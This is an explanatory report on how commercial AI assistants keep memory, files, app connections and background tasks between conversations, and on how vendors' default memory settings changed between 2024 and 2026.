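# Persistent memory in commercial AI assistants and the pressure against impermanence

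## What does an assistant keep between conversations, and what would it mean for it to forget?

A commercial AI assistant is a chat product that answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, a program that predicts text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Until 2024, these products generally started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. As of late 2026, most carry information from one conversation to the next, usually without the user asking, and many can also read the user's email and files.

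Cross-session memory means anything an assistant carries from one conversation into a later one. It covers several mechanisms, which differ in where the information is stored, who can see it and how it can be removed. A request to forget can remove information from one of them but leave it in the others.

### Weights, context and stored text

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Chatting with the model after release changes none of them, so the model itself carries nothing from one conversation to the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer, gives the example of praising a good answer, which leaves every weight unchanged. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, called the models stateless functions, meaning that they take in text, produce a continuation, and keep nothing from the exchange.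 Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which never changes.

Within a single conversation, the application makes up for this by resubmitting the conversation so far, or a summary of it, each time the user sends a message, together with the provider's instructions. The space that holds this text is called the context window. Cross-session memory works in a similar way. The application stores some text and puts a selection of it into the context window of a later conversation. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that a present-day chatbot's context window can hold the provider's instructions, the current chat, notes the user asked the chatbot to keep, and notes the provider's software has inferred from past chats.

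In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) compare an assistant's memory between conversations to rereading notes. They distinguish what a model learned in training, what is in its context now, and what the application stores for later. People call all three "memory", but what commercial assistants remember between conversations is almost entirely the third kind.

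In principle, an assistant can be made to forget what it stores as text in a database, because an engineer can find the line and erase it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory research, rates memory outside the model's weights as the kind with the best support for permissions and deletion records. It rates memory inside the weights worst, because a change there is hard to localise and undoing it may require retraining.

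Some information can still end up in a model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches that off. A fact that entered a later model this way would be much harder to remove. A few firms want to train user knowledge into weights deliberately. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram propose training a team's knowledge into a model of its own. Storing user knowledge in weights remains an exception for the main assistants.

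An assistant's behavior can also change from month to month even when its weights are frozen. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, point out that an agent (an assistant that takes actions as well as answering) effectively keeps changing as it compresses its history, revises stored facts and retrieves from a growing number of them. A test on launch day doesn't capture these changes.

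### The forms that continuity takes

A memory system needs more than a long context window or a search tool. Han and colleagues argue that it also needs rules for what information to store, when to update it, how to resolve contradictions and how to delete it. Commercial assistants combine several mechanisms, each with its own rules.

Saved memories, the simplest kind, are discrete notes about the user. During a conversation the model calls a function that records a line such as "is vegetarian", and the application silently adds that line to later chats. The user can ask for a note, but the assistant seems to write most of them unprompted. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, cites earlier research in which users had initiated only 4% of the memory entries in ChatGPT. Users can usually read these notes in a list and delete them one at a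 time. Notes stay as written, so they can become outdated. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of the company's newer memory system, describes someone who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and still gets restaurants there long after flying home.

The newer system, synthesised memory, is a profile that a background process builds and revises from many past chats. The process picks up facts that nobody asked it to keep and updates them over time, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. When ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in this way in 2025, Willison called the result a "dossier". The profile is harder to inspect than a list of notes. OpenAI shows users a summary but warns that it may leave things out, and Jarin and colleagues therefore distinguish visible memory from internal memory, which the user may never see. The profile is probably also harder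 to edit, since one sentence can draw on a dozen conversations.

Chat-history search looks up relevant passages from saved conversations when a new question seems to need them, without storing any new facts. It typically matches passages by meaning, using numerical representations called embeddings. Loomba and Leong give the example of a request for dinner ideas that doesn't mention gluten but brings up an old remark about it. In principle this is the easiest form of memory to undo, because the search can't retrieve a chat once it is gone.

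A project is a lasting workspace that keeps files, instructions and chats together, often with its own memory. Someone renovating a house might add the floor plans and a budget, which every chat in that project can then use. Keeping projects separate can protect the user. Claude, for instance, keeps each project's memory apart from the others, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. But a project can remain after the renovation ends. OpenAI keeps project files until somebody deletes the file or the project, or until an employer's retention policy removes them.

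Connectors differ from all of these because what they keep between conversations is permission. A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another account, such as email, until the user revokes it or it lapses. The assistant doesn't need to store anything about the account's contents because it can look again.

### Use and retention

Whether an assistant can use a fact is separate from whether the provider still stores it. The assistant can use only what may enter its context window. The retention period is how long the provider keeps the data on its systems, whether or not the assistant still uses them.

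The difference between what an assistant can use and what its company still stores is clearest after a deletion. When someone deletes data from a Google account, Google aims to remove it from view immediately and stop using it for personalisation. Clearing it from storage then takes around two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month, and encrypted backups can hold it for up to six months. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already detached from the account. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, although the chat stays out of history and memory unless the user saves it.

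A lawsuit made this gap much wider in 2025. During litigation with the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including ones users had deleted, so the company still held chats that the assistant had forgotten. The order did not cover enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) is partisan and calls the demand baseless, but it clearly describes what happened to the data. The deleted chats were kept in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, though as of that October OpenAI still held some data from April to September.

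Conversely, an assistant with a connector can use an email that its provider does not store until the assistant reads it into a chat.

Removing a fact from memory also differs from not disclosing it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested this on Gemma 3, a family of Google models, by deleting an exchange's entries from the stored conversation that the model reads. The model then disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when Ramesh instructed it to forget, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. One likely reason is that the exchange had already influenced the entries that remained. Commercial assistants store their notes as text, which is a different level from the one Ramesh edited, but a synthesised profile can have a similar problem because it may keep conclusions drawn from a source that has been deleted.

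### A knee operation

Suppose a user connects their mailbox to an assistant. Some months later, while planning a holiday, they mention once that they are recovering from a knee operation and attach a physiotherapist's exercise sheet to the message. The fact that they had the operation can now be stored in at least six places.

| Where the fact sits | How it got there | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
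| The chat | The user typed it | Deleting the chat |
| A saved memory | The assistant wrote a short note | Deleting the note |
| A synthesised profile | A background process inferred, say, limited mobility | Correcting or deleting the entry, and removing the chats that could regenerate it |
| An uploaded file | The user attached the exercise sheet | Deleting the stored file |
| A connected mailbox | The clinic sent an appointment letter | Deleting the email itself; cutting the link only blocks access |
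| Provider backups | The provider copies its systems as a matter of routine | Waiting for the retention period to run out |

Most people would start by deleting the chat. In ChatGPT, this doesn't delete any separate saved memory, or the exercise sheet if the product saved it as a file. In Claude, memory entries also remain after the conversation that produced them is deleted. This is a design decision, and an older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still documents for some business customers, worked differently. In that version, deleting a conversation also removed it from the synthesised memory within a day.

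If the user deletes the saved memory but not the chat, the sentence about the knee stays in their history, where a search can find it or a background process can pick it up again. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future reading, but OpenAI warns that conversations keep any data they have already used from a connected app. Files in a linked Google Drive also remain, and OpenAI says users can delete them only in Drive itself.

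Ordinary use creates more copies. A later chat about hotels with lifts may repeat the fact, and the user has to delete that chat too. If the assistant emails a hotel to ask for a ground-floor room, the hotel has the information, and the user can't delete that copy from their own account. Conversation text can also reach other services. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that three of them passed readable conversation text to a Microsoft service that records website sessions.

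Not every fact is stored in this many places. Claude leaves health topics out of its memory unless the user opts in, so it might never save the note about the knee, although the chat would still exist. OpenAI advises anyone who wants a remembered fact gone to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

### Impermanence

Deletion leaves the user to remove what an assistant has kept. Impermanence is a design in which an assistant's memory, access and running processes end with the task or at a fixed time. It depends on expiry, which removes a memory, file or permission at a set time without the user having to act.

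The first part is memory that expires. *Caching for the Future*, a 2026 research design that borrows from the memory of scrub jays, estimates how long each stored item will stay useful. It normally uses a language model to make the estimate. The fallback is a keyword rule that assigns two hours to text containing words like "today" or "temporary", 24 hours to tasks and meetings, ten days to procedures and 45 days to general facts. Such a rule can be rough. "Recovering from a knee operation" would count as a general fact and get 45 days, while "recovering from a knee procedure" would be mistaken for instructions and get ten. Expiry also differs from the way synthesised memory updates a profile. Changing "is recovering" to "had an operation last spring" makes the profile more accurate, but it still holds the medical history.

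The second part of forgetting is letting access lapse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides persistence into six kinds and treats lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An outdated note about a user's knee leads to an odd hotel suggestion, whereas an outdated permission over a mailbox can let software send mail in someone's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving an agent a stable identity record but only brief, narrow authority, which should be revoked on certain events, including the end of a task. The blog post *From Persistent to Ephemeral* goes further and proposes giving the agent a new identity for each task, which expires when the task ends.

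An assistant may also have processes that last until someone or something shuts them down. An agent may pause a job and resume it later, or wait for a trigger such as a new email, long after the user has stopped thinking about it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) therefore counts task lists, credentials, standing commitments and trigger conditions as part of an agent's persistent state, alongside its memory. An assistant can be temporary in some respects but not others. For example, a scheduled job with no memory of its last run may still have the credentials to access an inbox.

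People want assistants to forget for several reasons. One is privacy, since a remark made while planning a holiday can resurface in a chat about work. Another is that errors can persist. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend, after which the assistant concludes that the allergy has gone and bases later advice on that. An assistant that resets can make the same mistake, but the mistake ends with the conversation. *Always-On Agents* extends the concern to security, since a planted instruction or a lapsed permission can govern an action months later, and some safeguards for AI agents rely on the agents being temporary. Forgetting can also cause harm. Tech Policy Press, which asks whether an agent should by default remember everything or practise "selective amnesia", describes a user who kept medical details out of an agent's memory,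 forgot having done so, and ended up in hospital after eating a spring roll with peanut sauce.

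## How did memory become the normal setting between 2024 and 2026?

In February 2024, OpenAI was testing memory on a small share of ChatGPT accounts. By November 2026, Jarin and colleagues listed it as on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika. The only exception on their list was the assistant from the French company Mistral.

Vendors rarely turned memory on by default for everyone at once. They often started with a limited group, such as paying customers or residents of certain countries, and added more people later. Two users of the same product could therefore have opposite settings in the same month, depending on where they lived and whether an employer controlled the account.

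### ChatGPT's saved notes

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on February 13, 2024, with a small portion of free users and subscribers to its paid Plus plan. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), these users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and they could turn memory off in the settings. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and when the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to.

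OpenAI dates the launch of saved memories to April 2024. By September 5 of that year, they were available to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts. After feedback from the test, ChatGPT began telling users when it had updated its memory. Popular Science described memories as on by default in a guide to turning the feature off.

OpenAI later wrote that this first system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and compared it to talking to someone who had taken only a few notes. That description is hard to reconcile with *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which found that users had initiated only 4% of ChatGPT's memory entries and that 52% of memories contained psychological insights about the participants. Even in its simplest form, then, memory that was on by default recorded much that users had not asked it to keep.

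### From notes to whole conversations

On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan got this first, and OpenAI promised it to Team, Enterprise and education customers within weeks. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was making this a default and that some users were uncomfortable with how much information the service now had about them. Users who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out.

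For everyone else, the change applied to past chats as well as future ones. A subscriber might have typed freely for a year on the understanding that ChatGPT kept only a short list they could read. Now it could use the rest of their history too, without any action from them. This can still happen on a smaller scale, as OpenAI warns that if someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create memories from any chats still in their history.

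On June 3, 2025, free users also got what OpenAI called a lightweight version, which drew only on recent chats. The default now depended on location. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that the feature came on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland. Users there had to opt in, either through a prompt or, according to Neowin, in the settings.

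### How dreaming builds a profile

OpenAI calls the method behind these changes "dreaming". A first version arrived with the April 2025 update and worked alongside the saved list, because OpenAI found it wasn't good enough to work on its own. A much more capable version began rolling out on June 4, 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI describes it as a shared foundation for all users' memory.

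The saved list contains a fact only if the model noted it at the time. Dreaming can pick up a missed fact later, because it uses a background process that reads across many past conversations. The process combines what it finds into an account of the user, which OpenAI calls the memory state, and revises it as new conversations arrive and time passes. In a new chat, ChatGPT can draw on the parts that seem relevant. The user sees a summary of the account and can correct it, add to it or say which topics ChatGPT should raise.

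Suppose someone names their camera in March, asks about a waterproof housing in May and complains about a flash in June. No single remark seems worth saving, but together they describe the person's equipment. In a similar demonstration by OpenAI, a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a generic shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will control both flashes automatically.

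In another demonstration, ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore using remembered personal details: the user likes photographing wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. The seating preference is useful for choosing a restaurant, but few people would ask an assistant to record it, and a person may not realise they have disclosed it.

The profile can draw on more than chats. OpenAI lists saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user writes), stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can use, depending on the plan and region. The company sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history.

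The cost of computing seems to have delayed the extension to free users more than caution did. OpenAI says it could offer them a version of dreaming that was good enough and practical at that scale only after it cut the computing needed to serve them by about a factor of five. Plus and Pro users in the United States got the new system first. OpenAI said other countries, free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan, would follow over the coming weeks. By October 2026, OpenAI was calling the new system "improved memory" and the old list "legacy saved memories" on its help page. Users can switch between the two where both are available.

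### Gemini arrives later in Europe

Google used the same default from the start. In August 2025 it gave Gemini a setting that lets the assistant learn from past chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* states that the setting is on by default "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses". It launched first on Gemini 2.5 Pro in select countries, for both free and paid users (9to5Google, 2025). It was limited to adults with consumer accounts, according to TestingCatalog's *Google rolls out Temporary Chat in Gemini and new personalisation controls*.

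Free users got the setting at different times in different countries. In Canada, Google gave it to paying subscribers in 2025 and to everyone else in 2026, again on by default. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes the 2026 extension as a necessary foundation for Personal Intelligence, the company's wider effort to personalise Gemini.

The feature took longer to reach Europe. 9to5Google had expected it in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland within weeks, but the UK launch came more than eight months later, at the end of April 2026, according to eWeek's *Google Launches Gemini Personalisation Features in the UK* (2026). By then Google had renamed the setting "Memories" and added tools for importing a profile from a rival assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that the setting was on by default in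 the UK too, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes the same default for the European launch.

The two companies therefore treated Europeans differently. OpenAI offered its new memory to free users in Europe in June 2025 but asked them before turning it on. Google released its feature there later and turned it on by default. A delay like Google's protects people only until the launch, although it can look like a more protective default.

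### Copilot, Grok and Meta AI

Microsoft announced memory for the consumer version of Copilot in April 2025. Thurrott's *Microsoft Copilot is Getting New Memory and Personalization Features* reported that Copilot would remember what people talk about "with your permission". Microsoft states that personalisation is on by default wherever it is available, so in practice permission means that the user hasn't objected. Users see a notice with a link to the setting at the start of their first few conversations and periodically after that.

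Microsoft does not offer the consumer feature in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, or to anyone who hasn't signed in. Microsoft says Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. A separate feature, Copilot Health, can use health information, but only if the user opts in.

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, gained memory in the same month as Copilot. The feature began as a beta on the web and in the mobile apps. MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) reported that people in the EU and UK would have to wait for it. Users elsewhere could switch it off in the privacy settings, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*.

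Meta had started earlier, at the end of 2024, when its assistant, Meta AI, began remembering details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. In January 2025 the company announced a wider rollout in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of someone who turns down an omelette because they are vegan and gets vegan recipes from then on.

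Meta AI could also combine these memories with data Meta already held about users. In another of the company's examples, the assistant suggests tickets for a country music show based on its memory that the user has a partner and two children, their home location on Facebook, and the videos they have recently watched. Users could delete individual memories, but Maginative's *Meta AI Rolls Out New Memory and Personalization Features* reported that a Meta spokesperson had told TechCrunch that users could not opt out of the personalisation features. This went further than a default setting, which users can change.

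### Claude and Mistral take other routes

Anthropic was slower to make memory automatic. In August 2025, Claude could look up old conversations, but only when the user asked it to. Automatic memory went first to business customers, then to individual subscribers, and in March 2026 to free users. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to Cowork, its agent for longer tasks.

Anthropic says memory is now on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Searching past chats is also on by default but requires a paid plan, so on the Free plan Claude can remember a fact from an old conversation but can't search for the conversation itself.

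In 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's list of memories with a synthesised profile, and Anthropic made roughly the opposite change to Claude. Claude's older version summarised a user's chats into a single synthesis, which it updated every 24 hours. The current version keeps something closer to a list, saving separate topics as the conversation goes on. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can already take that into account. Both companies' changes meant that users lost less information between chats.

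Anthropic describes the older version as focused on work, whereas the current one also remembers the people and places in a user's life. Cowork can use this memory when it runs in the cloud, but not when it runs on the user's own computer. If a user asks it to draft an update for their manager, for example, it already has a record of who the manager is and how they like updates written. Anything that comes up during the task can also carry over into ordinary chats.

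Anthropic is more cautious about sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics. Users can opt in to having Claude remember these subjects, but the choice does not apply to earlier conversations. Similarly, if a user pauses memory and later turns it back on, Claude does not add the chats from the pause to its memory.

Mistral is the only vendor on Jarin and colleagues' list that asks users to opt in to memory. In September 2025 it released a beta feature called Memories to all users of its assistant, then named Le Chat and now Vibe. Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) quotes a user who said "I need a hammer, not a friend" and wanted memory to stick to the task.

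Mistral AI's Vibe keeps its Memories feature off unless the user accepts a pop-up at first login or turns it on later. *What is the Memories feature?* explains that the company asks for consent partly because it cannot always tell sensitive data from other data. Once a user agrees, Vibe saves details automatically, much as its rivals do. The pop-up is a low barrier, and many people probably click through it, but those who ignore it get an assistant without persistent memory.

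### Accounts that an employer controls

At work, the employee and the account administrator can each decide whether an assistant remembers. Vendors disagree about what the default should be.

Microsoft turns memory on by default in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Its original announcement said it would do so, though Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) found Microsoft's announcements inconsistent about whether general release was due in July or September 2025. Bothra (2025), a senior program manager at Microsoft, confirmed the default in October for everyone with an enterprise Copilot licence in the post *Unlock the power of personalization*. Users can turn memory off for themselves, and administrators can turn it off for particular people or the whole organisation.

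In that version, Bothra explains, Copilot saved information only when the user clearly intended it to. It would remember "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but would save nothing from a request to write some Python code. Microsoft then expanded the feature. *MC1158329* (2025), a notice to administrators, describes personalisation based on chat history, with a preview from November 2025 and general release from mid-September 2026. Existing administrator settings carry over, so an organisation that accepted the narrow version by doing nothing will probably get the wider one in the same way.

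Another notice, Microsoft's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), describes a memory that extends beyond conversations with the assistant to highlights of the user's emails, chats and meetings. It is also enabled by default. Microsoft planned to start introducing it in September 2025 and revised the timetable in February 2026.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from turning memory on by default for organisations. In the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, the organisation-wide switch is on by default. In the current version, memory is off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. The owner and then each user must separately allow Claude to remember sensitive topics. Organisations with health-privacy, public-sector or custom data retention agreements can't use memory at all.

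Anthropic's help page doesn't explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that the new memory is harder to fit into a company's record-keeping, since its entries can outlast the conversations they came from. The new version also passes information to an agent that carries out tasks, so an employer may want to make a deliberate choice about using it.

OpenAI comes somewhere in between. On ChatGPT Business (formerly Team), both the workspace owner and individual members can switch memory off, but members lose their saved memories if the owner does so. An employee who joins a Business workspace can choose to merge their personal account into it, and OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* warns that their conversations and memories then move too, irreversibly. Someone who never changed the default on their personal account could bring two years of remembered details into a workspace their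 employer controls, although colleagues can't see those memories.

OpenAI disables its new system, improved memory, by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a Regulated Workspace. Administrators can make it available, but OpenAI's agreement with these customers on handling protected health information doesn't cover it, and the company tells them not to enter such information when using it. The exception applies only to improved memory, which OpenAI treats as distinct from the older saved memories.

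### The defaults in late 2026

The table below shows the default memory settings. It relies mainly on the vendors' help pages and on Jarin and colleagues' November 2026 list. The entry for Meta AI describes its launch in January 2025.

| Product and account | Default | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | On | In 2025, free users in Europe had to agree before ChatGPT drew on past chats |
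| ChatGPT Business and ordinary Enterprise | Probably on | Owners can turn it off for everyone |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare; Enterprise with Regulated Workspace | Improved memory off | An administrator must make it available |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | On | Sensitive topics are off; chat search requires a paid plan |
| Claude Team and Enterprise, current version | Off | An owner must turn it on |
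| Claude Enterprise, older version | On | An owner can turn it off |
| Gemini, personal | On | Adults only at launch; UK launch in April 2026, also on |
| Copilot, personal | On | Requires sign-in; unavailable in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, enterprise licence | On | Administrators can turn it off |
| Grok | On | Unavailable in the EU and UK at its April 2025 launch |
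| Meta AI | On at launch in the US and Canada | Personalisation had no opt-out at launch |
| Mistral Vibe | Off | The user must enable it |

Some newer features that retain more information are optional. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) described it as optional. On Business accounts it is off by default, and an administrator must enable it before members can opt in. The following month OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Users have to create one, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list Enterprise access as off by default.

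These features may not stay optional. ChatGPT's memory also began as a limited test, and within 14 months it covered subscribers' whole chat histories by default. Computer History already builds on that default, because on Business accounts it works only if the user has memory turned on.

Nearly every major assistant now has memory on by default for adults signed in to a personal account, though Gemini adopted this default in the UK only in 2026. Defaults for workplace accounts vary much more. Microsoft leaves memory on, Anthropic now leaves it off, and OpenAI's default depends on how sensitive the customer's data is. Even on personal accounts, default memory mostly covers everyday facts and preferences, because Claude and Copilot are designed to leave out health and other sensitive subjects unless the user chooses otherwise.

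## How do projects, connected apps and background tasks extend what persists?

Between conversations, an assistant may keep not only facts about the user but also a project's files, a connection to a mailbox, and a task that runs every Monday morning. Each of these has its own settings. For instance, turning memory off in ChatGPT does not disconnect a mailbox, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

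### Project-only memory

Anthropic brought projects to Claude in June 2024, and OpenAI brought them to ChatGPT that December. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar workspace called Notebooks.

In ChatGPT, a project's instructions override the user's general ones. Users can add files to a project, link a Google Drive folder or Slack channel, or save a useful answer for use in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a project can hold five files on the Free plan, 25 on Go and Plus, and 40 on Pro and the workplace plans. Users can create as many projects as they like.

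In August 2025, OpenAI added project-only memory, which keeps a project's conversations separate from all others. OpenAI promised in its release notes that nothing from such a project would carry over into chats outside it. Willison, who had asked for something similar that May, called it the feature he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explained that users had to switch to it themselves because new projects started on the default setting. What that default allows depends on the plan.

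| Memory setting in ChatGPT | Project chats use saved memories | Project chats can draw on outside chats | Outside chats can draw on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, personal and Business plans | Yes | Yes, except those in project-only projects | Yes |
| Default, Enterprise and Edu | Yes | No | No |
| Project-only | No | No | No |

On a personal account, a project about looking for a new job can influence a general chat about weekend plans unless the user changes the setting. Users have to change it separately for each project. They can also switch a project to project-only later, and ChatGPT then removes the project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere, which may take a few hours.

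Project-only memory requires the user to turn on memory for the whole account, even if they want ChatGPT to remember one project and nothing else. It also can't be used with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks. OpenAI offers no list of what a project remembers. To stop ChatGPT using a conversation, the user has to delete it or, where the settings allow, move it to another project.

Shared projects always use project-only memory, which keeps one member's personal memories out of answers that colleagues can read. The setting is permanent, even if the owner later removes every other member.

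Claude automatically keeps each project's memory separate and limits searches of past chats to the project in which the user makes them. ChatGPT users on personal plans have to find and select the option to separate projects this way.

### How an app stays connected

ChatGPT gained third-party apps in October 2025, on free as well as paid accounts. Some of them, such as Tripadvisor, connect immediately, while others ask the user to sign in, according to SlashGear's *5 Apps You Might Not Want To Use With ChatGPT Right Now*. Most connectors to private accounts rely on OAuth, a standard way to let one service use an account on another without learning the password. Connecting Gmail, for example, works roughly like this:

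1. The assistant sends the user's browser to Google's own sign-in page, so the password goes only to Google.
2. Google lists the permissions the assistant wants, known as scopes, and the user approves or refuses them.
3. If the user approves, Google returns a one-time code. The assistant's servers exchange it for an access token, a string of characters that they must present with every request for mail.
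4. The access token soon expires, so the servers also obtain a longer-lived refresh token. They send this to Google whenever they need a new access token, and the user sees nothing.
5. The renewals continue until somebody revokes the connection or Google stops accepting the refresh token. The user then has to sign in again.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use this method. Anthropic tells developers that Claude requests a refresh token wherever the other service advertises the option. Claude then renews its access up to five minutes before the old token expires, or as soon as the service rejects it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company encrypts stored tokens and keeps them out of the model's input, which makes it harder for a malicious email to get the model to reveal them.

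Access tokens expire quickly, which limits the damage if someone steals one, but the connection can outlast them. How long it lasts depends mostly on the connected service. Under Google's long-standing rules for developers, a refresh token expires after six months without use. Microsoft's normally expires after 90 days, but the app receives a new one each time it uses the old one. An assistant that checks a mailbox every day would reach neither limit.

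When renewal fails, people treat it as a fault. In *MCP PKCE oAuth flow is not using refresh token*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user whose connection kept dropping called the product unusable. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue and that the software didn't reliably use the refresh token to renew access silently. An answer on Microsoft's support site calls the lack of an automatic renewal setting in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, a "current limitation". People with working connections rarely post on support forums, so these threads can't show what most users want, but they suggest that vendors regard uninterrupted access as the correct behaviour.

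*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends the alternative, a credential that ends with the task. OAuth could already come close to this. If an assistant never requested a refresh token, it would lose access when the first access token expired, and the user would have to approve the next job. In some cases, Google also lets people share a copy of their data with another company once, or grant access for 30 or 180 days.

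ChatGPT asks for fresh approval for high-stakes actions. Some plugins, which are packages of apps and instructions, let users trade shares or other assets. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users must confirm each trade separately, even if they have saved a permission.

### What the connection allows

Users have little control over how much access they grant. Google's consent screen lets them tick individual permissions, but OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells them to choose "Select all". They can choose to connect fewer Google apps, but must accept every permission requested for each one. For Gmail, OpenAI lists a scope called gmail.modify, which covers reading, sending and changing messages, but not permanently deleting them. Someone who only wants a summary of their inbox therefore also grants permission to send mail from it.

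A second set of controls determines when ChatGPT must ask before using that power. ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically unless another policy applies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Actions such as sending an email or deleting a file may need further approval. Users can choose a stricter setting that makes ChatGPT ask before it even reads anything, and on some personal connections they can choose "Always allow". A stricter setting doesn't withdraw ChatGPT's access, which ends only when the user disconnects the account.

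OpenAI tells administrators that when it adds features that need more Google permissions, existing connections stay in place, but users may have to reconnect before they can use the new features. Users may therefore be asked for consent again when features are added, but normally not just because time has passed.

Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT does not delete the past chats that used it. Memories can remain too, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may create them from what it reads in a connected app, although some sources block this. A fact from an old email could therefore stay in the user's profile after they disconnect the mailbox. ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with the apps it uses.

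OpenAI now keeps fewer copies of people's files from connected apps than it did. In June 2026, its whitepaper distinguished ordinary apps, which fetch data when needed and make no long-term copy, from "sync" apps, which copied files into a searchable index updated hourly. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators and individual users can no longer use sync, although other OpenAI help pages still describe a version that administrators manage. Without the index, the assistant depends more on being able to open the original files at any time.

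### Google's Personal Intelligence

*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced on January 14 that paying subscribers in the United States could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini with a single tap. Google already stores its users' Gmail messages and photos, so it doesn't need another company's permission to let Gemini read them. It still asked users first by leaving the connections off by default.

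Woodward, a Google vice president, described using the feature while buying tyres. Gemini suggested an all-weather set after finding family road trips in Google Photos, then read the car's licence plate from a picture. Woodward also warned that the system can misread what it finds. Hundreds of photos at a golf course might suggest that someone loves golf, when they go because their son plays.

To use Personal Intelligence, people also have to let Google keep other records. They must leave on the setting that saves their Gemini activity. Personalisation from Search or YouTube requires saving those histories too, and connecting Photos requires turning on face grouping and telling Google which face is theirs.

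Once someone opts in, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat. They can turn it off for one conversation, but it comes back on in the next. That conversation still remains in their history and can shape later answers, unless they use a temporary chat.

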